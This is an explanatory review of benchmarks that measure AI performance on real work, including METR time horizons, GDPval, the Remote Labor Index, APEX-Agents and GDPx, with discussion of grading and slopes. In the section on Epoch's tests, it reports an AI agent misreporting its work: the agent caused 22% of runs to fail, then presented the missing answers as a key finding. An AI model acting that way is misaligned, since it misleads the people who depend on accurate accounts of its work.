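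To measure how long tasks take people, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the longer tasks while it recorded their screens, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing quickly. Its own staff did the very short ones. A task's duration is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. METR estimated the duration of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. It then gave AI agents the same tools as the people, ran each agent about eight times on every task, and had software score the results.

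For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve relating the probability of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Across 13 models released since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. A revision of the same paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes.

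Success on half of attempts is not a high standard of reliability, and at an 80% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only about 15 minutes. Task length can also predict a model's average success rate well without identifying which tasks the model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the organization updates as it tests new models, reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

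### Explanations for the different slopes

Mertens and colleagues calculate a slope of −1.08 for METR's data, four times as steep as the −0.27 for their own MIT data. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks, making the tasks ten times longer would reduce its success rate to 34% under METR's slope and 53% under MIT's.

One possible reason is that METR included tasks that take only a few seconds, which almost every recent model can do. These could raise the short end of the curve and make it steeper. When the MIT team left out the shortest tasks and estimated METR's slope again, it was still −0.99, so very short tasks account for little of the difference.

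Workers may also have misjudged how long the assignments would take. Random errors of this kind flatten a slope because they mix some short tasks in with the long ones and vice versa. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting from a true slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to the durations. The slope fell to −0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5. Half of all workers would then have to be off by more than that, for example by reporting a one-hour task as less than 11 minutes or more than five and a half hours. The researchers consider this implausible. They are probably right about random guessing, but the time a task takes can also depend heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

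Combining many models in one regression could also flatten the curve. If weak models fail beyond ten minutes and strong ones beyond ten hours, their average success rate declines gradually with task length, even though each model has a sharp limit. But Mertens and colleagues did not find steeper slopes when they fit models separately in their April data. In July, adjusting for differences between models left the slope at −0.25, and adjusting for differences between occupations made it flatter still, at −0.17.

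The problem seems to affect METR's figure more. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks models could complete 80% of the time were roughly a fifth as long as those they could complete half the time. For a single logistic curve, that corresponds to a slope of about −2. The −1.08 slope is probably flatter because it averages over models as different as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If so, the contrast between the two studies is larger for individual models than in the published slopes.

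Mertens and colleagues instead favor the explanation that the tasks themselves differ. METR's tasks have definite answers. A program either works or it doesn't, and a longer one gives a model more chances to make an error that ruins the result. Much office work is more forgiving. For example, a manager may accept a project plan with one vague paragraph. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the idea of a chain in which only some steps depend on each other.

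But they have not tested this explanation directly, and the results for software occupations cast some doubt on it. In April, the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.25, no steeper than for office work in general. If subject matter were the main reason, that slope should have been closer to the one for METR's tasks. The format of the MIT assignments may matter more. Models had a 700-word limit and no tools, so their answer to a week-long assignment was often a plan for the work. Writing that plan may take no more dependent steps than answering a short assignment, which would explain the flat curve.

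METR's tasks may also make the drop look sharper or more regular than it would be on other tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored most of their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as having a limited resource or needing real-time coordination. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, but the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

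In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The small rise in difficulty between two and 30 minutes does not explain the MIT result, because about 90% of the MIT tasks were at least half an hour long.

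### Could lenient grading flatten the slope?

METR's software rejects a program that fails its tests, while MIT's graders could accept an answer because they missed a mistake in it. If this happened often, it would raise the measured success rate most where bad answers were most common. If success actually fell steeply with task length, those would be the long tasks, so the curve would look flatter than it really was.

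How much flatter depends on how lenient the graders were. Suppose the true slope is −1.08, graders accept every good answer, and they also accept a fixed share of the bad ones. Suppose also that the apparent acceptance rate is 60% before tasks become ten times longer. Then simple arithmetic gives the following:

| Share of bad answers accepted | True acceptance rate before the increase | Apparent slope |
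|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | −0.95 |
| 30% | 43% | −0.64 |
| 50% | 20% | −0.25 |

Lenient grading could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if graders accepted about half of all bad answers. This is possible, since the experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the errors planted in ratings of teaching videos. However, a bad answer often has several errors or is visibly incomplete, which gives a grader more than one chance to reject it. If graders accepted closer to 30% of bad answers, lenient grading would explain about half of the gap. The effect would be larger if they checked answers to long assignments less thoroughly than answers to short ones.

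Mertens and colleagues found almost the same slope for participants who passed all four attention checks (−0.267) and those who failed one (−0.272), which suggests that careless grading did not flatten the slope. But even a careful grader can miss an error that requires checking facts or recalculating a budget. Raising the passing score did not make the slope steeper either. In April it was −0.31 for a score of at least 7, −0.30 for at least 8 and −0.23 for a 9. This suggests that a low passing mark did not flatten the slope, but it does not rule out leniency, because graders who overlook errors will give some bad answers an 8 or a 9.

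METR found that its agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when software ran a set of tests, because code that passes tests may still be unusable. It would help to grade the same answers both ways across a wide range of task lengths.

### METR's newer measurements

METR's original horizons of about an hour are now far out of date. By early 2026 its tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low.

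METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long they would take people. METR (2026) added longer tasks in January but had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used new and harder tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Progress was less even on work that requires judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical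 arguments.

Researchers disagree about whether such growth is exponential, meaning that the horizon multiplies by the same factor in each period. In its original data, METR found that an exponential trend fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up toward infinity. It rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data could produce very different estimates of its ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian criticize how METR estimates individual horizons but do not challenge the exponential growth. The fall in doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months suggests that growth has been faster than a single exponential, although changing the set of tasks can also affect the trend.

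Horizons can grow exponentially while success rates rise gradually. In the MIT equation, the same yearly gain in log-odds makes feasible task length grow exponentially and the success rate follow an S-shaped curve. Charts of horizons and success rates can therefore give very different impressions of the same progress.

The choice matters most when a job needs high reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that others extrapolated from METR's benchmark. For an 80% success rate on the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. A flatter slope would also produce short horizons at 80%. In the April MIT data, frontier models had 50% horizons of hours or days, but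 their 80% horizons never exceeded about five minutes. Naam's comparison relies on converting scores from another index into METR horizons, so the exact ratios are less certain than the direction of the gap.

The chance of success on a particular kind of task rises faster on METR's figures than on MIT's, even though MIT's doubling time is shorter, at 2.7 months against 3.6. If METR's 80% horizon is still about a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 50% horizon must grow from a fifth of a task's length to five times its length for the success rate to rise from 20% to 80%. That takes about 4.6 doublings, or some 17 months at the latest pace and two years and eight months at the original one. In the MIT equation, the same rise takes 6.7 years.

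## OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals

The MIT study had no human answers to compare with the AI's. OpenAI paid professionals to do job tasks and asked other professionals to compare the results with the AI's. It named the benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), after gross domestic product (GDP), because it drew the occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy.

### Nine sectors and 44 occupations

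The researchers began with nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government, finance and health care. Among occupations in which most of the work is digital, they chose the five with the highest total pay in each sector, except in retail trade, where they chose four. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, software developers, concierges and private detectives. Workers in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

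OpenAI used its model GPT-4o to decide which occupations were digital. The model labelled each of an occupation's O\*NET tasks as manual or digital, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with extra weight for tasks that are more important, relevant or frequent. Counter and rental clerks just passed, at 64%. GPT-4o labelled answering the phone as digital and greeting customers as manual. The digital label also covered knowledge work in general, which helps explain why registered nurses scored 81% even though much of nursing happens at a bedside. GDPval tests only the part of such jobs that produces a file or text.

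### How professionals wrote the tasks

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten and paid the writers at least $40 an hour. Each writer turned work from their own career into a request, often with files attached, and supplied the finished document, spreadsheet or other product that a boss or client would receive. OpenAI's models screened the drafts for problems, such as a task that seemed to need only five minutes of work. At least three people then reviewed each task, including someone from the same occupation who checked that a colleague could do it with the information provided.

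GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released the prompts and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores below come from those 220. About two thirds of the tasks require at least one file. The median released task would take a professional five hours, and the longest would take 100. The released tasks represent 208 O\*NET tasks, far fewer than the 6,648 in the July version of the MIT data.

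Patwardhan and colleagues print one request in full on a conference poster. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii manages bookings for a scheme that lets new members live on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge must write a PDF procedure that shows colleagues how to enter these reservations. One Word file lists the steps and another contains screenshots of the software. The PDF has to combine the two, look professionally branded, and work in print and on a screen.

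The graders judge the guide itself, whereas an MIT answer could count as good with only a promised link to one.

### Blind comparisons and first results

Graders worked in the occupation each task came from. They read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, including the professional's. Seven models each attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

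The graders could sometimes tell which work came from AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content, so that graders judged what the models had produced.

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Where OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|---|
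| GPT-4o | 12.5% | First results, 2025 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | First results, 2025 |
| o3 | 35.2% | First results, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | First results, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | First results, 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | Release page, December 2025 |
| Best model | Roughly 74% | Conference poster, 2026 |

The paper calls the first four figures win rates and defines a win as work that graders preferred to the professional's. However, OpenAI's release page, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, gives GPT-5 a score of 38.8% for wins and ties together. That is so close to 39.0% that the paper's figures almost certainly include ties as well. The 74% appears only on the poster for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The conference paper reports a best result of 47.6%, so it and the poster support very different conclusions about whether AI matches professionals. Even the 70.9% is out of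 date, because GPT-5.2 is now a year old.

Progress on GDPval has been much faster than in the MIT data. The log-odds of a win or tie rose by 1.5 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which came out about 15 months apart. In the MIT equation for frontier models, 15 months of progress adds about 0.5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the log-odds on GDPval rose by another 1.35 in four months.

One likely reason is that GDPval scores depend partly on skills the MIT study does not test, such as building a spreadsheet or noticing that text runs off a slide. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as better at creating spreadsheets and presentations, which are a good part of GDPval. A model can therefore improve a lot on GDPval without getting much better at writing a lesson plan.

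### How often graders agreed, and how bad the failures were

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had picked winners by tossing coins. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement.

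Chance agreement is even higher for weak models. Two graders who each picked the professional over GPT-4o 87.5% of the time, without looking at the work, would agree in about 78% of cases. The researchers found that graders agreed most often about weak models, and they attributed this to the models' work being easier to tell apart from a person's. Chance could also account for some of the higher agreement. The researchers did not use the standard statistics that correct for chance, which they considered less suitable for a three-point score, although versions exist for ordered scores.

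Much of the AI work that lost to a professional's was still usable. OpenAI asked other experts to review a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 3% of its deliverables as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They rated about 26% as bad and unfit for use, and about 48% as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the other 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5's work was better.

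GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the sample was typical and all the work that won or tied was usable, about 18% of GPT-5's work was unfit for use and about 2% was catastrophic. A 2% rate of dangerous errors could rule out unsupervised use in a hospital, regardless of the model's win rate.

### Holding the models fixed

Both studies evaluated GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so comparing their results can help show how much of the difference in scores comes from the method. Mertens and colleagues plot a curve for each model but do not list each one's acceptance rate. However, their regressions give predictions for large models released in 2025, a group of 14 that includes both. The table uses the predictions for a five-hour task, the median length in GDPval.

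| Study | Standard | Models | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Usable without edits (7 or higher) | 14 large models from 2025 | 64% |
| MIT | At least as good as an average worker's (8 or higher) | 14 large models from 2025 | 54% |
| MIT | Better than an average worker's (9) | 14 large models from 2025 | 30% |
| GDPval | At least as good as the professional's | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
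| GDPval | At least as good as the professional's | GPT-5 | 39% |
| GDPval | Fit for use, estimated from the second look at losses | GPT-5 | About 82% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are probably somewhat better than the average of the 14 models. The MIT equation that includes release dates predicts that a frontier model released in August 2025 would give usable answers to a five-hour task 68% of the time, instead of 64%.

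The two studies' most comparable measures are MIT's "average worker" score and GDPval's win-or-tie rate. GDPval's rate is only about 6 to 15 percentage points lower. A gap in that direction is expected, because a professional with 14 years of experience, whom OpenAI selected from ten applicants, should be harder to match than an average worker.

The results depend far more on the standard than on the study. GPT-5's score on GDPval roughly doubles, from 39% to 82%, if its work only has to be usable rather than as good as the professional's. In the MIT data, the success rate falls from 64% to 30% when the standard rises from "usable" to "better than average".

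The 82% is higher than the MIT study's 64%, which is more surprising because GDPval's tasks look harder. The two studies defined usable differently. MIT required that the work need no edits, while OpenAI's graders asked only whether it was acceptable and could be used. MIT also gave its models only a short prompt, while OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and tested other companies' models through their apps to get the best performance from them. Those tools may have more than made up for the harder tasks.

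Both studies also gave the models most of the context they needed, which raises scores. In one experiment, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

GDPval's graders, unlike MIT's, saw a professional's version beside the AI's, which makes omissions obvious. This should lower GDPval's scores.

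Random disagreement between graders pushes GDPval's scores toward 50%. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, there are no ties, and each grader gets about 18% of comparisons wrong. Two graders would then agree about 71% of the time, and with perfect graders, GPT-5 would have scored 33% instead of 39%. Some of the actual disagreement is a matter of taste, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect. The same errors would have lowered the score of GPT-5.2, which was above 50%.

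### Why did models do worst on plain text?

The MIT study tests only text, the format on which models did worst in GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues report in their appendix that GPT-5 led on pure text, but that every model had low win rates there. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the figures from their chart. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 14% on plain text, compared with 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs, 48% on PowerPoint files and 50% on other formats. GPT-5 scored 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files.

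This is odd, because writing text is what language models do most directly. One explanation is that there were very few text tasks, so a handful of unusually hard ones could have produced the result. Claude scored 47.6% overall and between 45% and 50% on every format other than plain text. If these scores include ties and each task belongs to one format, plain text made up at most about 7% of the comparisons, or around 15 tasks.

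The text tasks also differed in kind, as the researchers point out. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes an OpenAI task in which a government service representative answers a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement scheme for federal employees. The representative submits only the text of an email, but has to find the rules online first. An MIT assignment would have included those rules in the prompt.

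Layout may also have helped models in the other formats, since good design can make up for mediocre content in a PDF but not in an email. Claude's scores are consistent with this. The researchers found that it was especially good at formatting and slide design, and it lost more than GPT-5 did when the deliverable was plain text. But they did not test the idea, for example by showing graders the same content with and without formatting.

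Within GDPval, AI did worse on text tasks than on tasks involving files. This undermines one simple explanation for MIT's higher figures, that text is easier for AI than files. Differences in the standard and the graders are better explanations. The finding does not mean that MIT's 60% should be 14% or 22%, because the tasks and the standard were different. It is also a reason not to apply GDPval's overall score, which comes almost entirely from files, to jobs that consist mainly of writing messages.

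### What checking does to the time saved

When OpenAI launched GDPval, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. That compares the time a model takes to respond with the time a professional takes to do the work, and leaves out checking. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the task whenever the result is not good enough:

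expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a task that would take a professional 404 minutes alone, and reviewing its work took 109 minutes. Its win rate was 0.39, so the professional would still have to do the task in the other 61% of cases. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 therefore makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast, even though the model is 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the professional would take longer than without it, because reviewing bad work would take more time than the occasional success would save.

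The formula is probably too pessimistic about rework, because it includes the time to start again whenever the professional could have done better, even though about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables were acceptable. If the professional redid only the 18% that were unfit for use, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, a little less than half the time the task takes without AI. However, the formula is too optimistic about mistakes, because it leaves out the harm from those the reviewer misses. The researchers acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

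### Criticisms and OpenAI's replies

The comparison is limited by its use of one-shot tasks. A model receives complete instructions and delivers its work without feedback, whereas a professional can ask what the client wants and revise a draft. Graders rated 89% of the released tasks as well specified, which is unlikely to be true of most requests at work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* interprets the first results as showing that AI can handle discrete, well-defined projects when all the context fits in a prompt. OpenAI agrees that the one-shot format is a limitation and says it is working on more interactive tasks. It also excluded work that depends on tacit knowledge, personal data, specialized company software or communication between people, so a high score is little evidence of how well AI can do the parts of a job that involve dealing with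 others.

A second objection is that appearance may sway graders. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers prompted GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before finishing. This eliminated the black squares and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, even though its knowledge of law or nursing had not changed.

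OpenAI considers structure, style and appearance part of professional quality, and counts judging them among GDPval's strengths. This is reasonable for a slide deck that a client will see, but less so if layout distracts graders from errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons, factual errors came up in only about 2% to 3% of all samples for each of four models. These figures include only errors that graders noticed and thought worth mentioning. OpenAI does not report planting errors to see how many graders missed, so GDPval, like the MIT study, does not measure how many errors go unnoticed.

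OpenAI also has an interest in the results. It designed the tasks, paid the graders, and sells some of the models. Tejal Patwardhan told Axios that GDPval is a key way for the company to measure its progress toward artificial general intelligence, which gives it a reason to train models to do well on such tasks. However, the first results put a competitor's model ahead of OpenAI's own by almost nine percentage points, which would be unlikely if the company had rigged the test in its favor. OpenAI released the 220 tasks so that others could run them, but it withheld the professionals' original deliverables because they might reveal sensitive information. Outsiders who want to repeat the comparison with professionals would have to hire experts to do the work again.

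### GDPval-AA: the same tasks without experts

Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the 220 released tasks. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, each model can browse the web and run commands on a computer, and the results come from blind comparisons of pairs of deliverables. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version used a single AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The current version uses a panel of judges.

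The comparisons are between two models, and nobody compares either with a professional. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, counting a tie as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

In the first version, GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1428 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1399. With a 29-point difference, the judge would be expected to favor GPT-5.2 about 54% of the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates the other models relative to it. Ratings from the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable.

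The main thing lost with an Elo rating is the comparison with human professionals. OpenAI's 47.6% measures how often graders thought a model had matched a professional. An Elo rating measures only how a model compares with other models, so a model could rank first even if all of them produced unusable work.

Replacing experts with AI judges also makes the grading less reliable, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5 and gave it scoring guides written by experts. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, and the grader's improvement over that was about three quarters as large as a second expert's. The grader is useful because each comparison would otherwise take an expert more than an hour, but OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for human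 experts.

The average does not show a bias that matters for ranking models. OpenAI's grader agreed less with the experts when it judged strong OpenAI models, and the researchers cite evidence that AI models tend to rate their own answers more highly. Gemini 3 Pro may have favored Google's models in a similar way. Using a panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but it cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as giving higher ratings to long and confident prose.

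Some work is also difficult for software to inspect. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading. Its grader had no internet access, could run programs only in Python, and processed sounds other than speech poorly, which seriously limited its ability to judge an audio technician's work.

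## Tests of whole projects and long assignments

A GDPval task gives the model its instructions and files in one request. Tests of longer work require more of the AI agent, which may have to find the relevant facts among many files, operate professional software and deliver a complete product. Early mistakes also affect later work. If an agent misreads one measurement in an architecture project, the floor plan and every image based on it will be wrong.

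Graders usually pass or fail such work as a whole, so one serious fault can outweigh everything the agent did well. The research group Epoch AI saw this when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for employees.

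### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mainly from jobs that freelancers had already done. Most of the team worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety or at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects. Each comes with a brief, any files the job requires, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

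One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client supplies. Another is a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, delivered as a 3D model and as photorealistic images in two colors of gold.

For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether the agent's work passes. It passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

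The standard resembles GDPval's win-or-tie rate, but evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, whereas a GDPval comparison took more than an hour. Eleven minutes is enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but may not be enough to find a subtle error in an engineering model. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. As with GDPval's weakest models, chance could account for much of this agreement, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every deliverable that had passed, which protects better against wrongly accepted work. They expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

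In the first results, from October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or about 1.2%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some deliverables had more than one problem. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

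### Thirteen months of results

The best score rose slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure, 41.3% for Fable 5.2, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was far ahead of other strong models, so its score is not typical of AI in late 2026.

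These results made a statistic in the publicity for the MIT study out of date within about three months. On April 6, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) said that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That fits Opus 4.6's score, which implies a failure rate of 95.8%. By July the best agent's failure rate was 84%, and by November it was below 59%.

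Changes to the test contributed to the rise, along with better models. The original tests capped each agent's spending at $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The July tests had a cap of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center did not report rerunning the 2025 agents under these conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better models. The higher budget also matters commercially, because $150 is three quarters of what the median project cost a client.

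Even Fable 5's better work often had a disqualifying flaw. Its engagement ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center thought a client would have rejected it.

The Center also tried to replace the evaluators with an AI judge, after adjusting it to match human decisions on earlier models. The judge passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. One GPT-5.5 project shows how this can happen. The client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could discover only by opening it in the right software. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it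 was useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they could do.

### APEX-Agents

Agents score much higher on long assignments in banking, law and consulting. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), Vidgen, Mann and colleagues had investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers write 480 tasks. The tasks are set in 33 simulated workplaces, where an agent has to search shared files and use several applications. They include reviewing contracts, valuing companies in spreadsheets and reconciling survey data (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026). Most require a written answer, and the rest require the agent to create or edit a file. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion.

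In January 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks on one attempt. By late September, the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* looked like this:

| Model | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% ± 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% ± 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% ± 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% ± 5.1 |

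The margins of error are too wide to say which of the top two is better. The leaderboard also links to a revised version of the tasks, so the rise from 24.0% to 75.5% may partly reflect changes to the test.

Developers may also have trained their models on the tasks or similar ones, since Vidgen and colleagues published all the prompts, criteria and model answers. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of their 240 projects private to prevent this. Mercor's results on another test suggest this concern is reasonable. Mercor added its own questions to BrowseComp, a public test of web research. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original and 73.0% on the extended version, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 85.8% to 48.2%. The new questions may just be harder, but training on the public ones or similar ones could also explain part of the drop.

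Mercor has a commercial interest in these tests. It sells experts' labor to AI developers, who use it to train and evaluate models, so it benefits if developers compete on tests that experts write. Outside replication would therefore be useful, and the public release makes it possible. Given the top score of 75.5%, though, Mercor's commercial interest is little reason to suspect that it made AI look weak.

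### GDPx and the choice of tasks

The lowest scores come from *GDPx*, a benchmark released at the start of November 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and AI. SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialized companies to produce its 206 tasks, which span 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%.

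SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks from O\*NET or by share of GDP, as OpenAI did for GDPval. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models are worth their high price, so anyone tracking those models should test them there. Difficult tasks also still separate the best models after easier tests no longer can.

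This is a good argument for a test that ranks frontier models, but estimating how much of the economy's work AI can do requires a sample of that work. Mazeika and colleagues advertised for freelancers in each of 43 suitable Upwork categories, and the freelancers' projects took about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. The 41.3% can therefore serve as a rough estimate for a certain kind of freelance work. However, the final projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude anything that requires teamwork or conversation with the client.

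GDPx's 19.3% can't be interpreted that way, because its makers deliberately chose hard tasks. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law when GDPx launched, although Opus 5.5 had passed 73.5% of the APEX-Agents tasks in banking, law and consulting about a month earlier. Neither score measures the share of legal or financial work that AI can do. GDPx's makers also chose fields by their expected value to AI companies, so the test would not show whether AI is unexpectedly useful in a field they left out, such as insurance.

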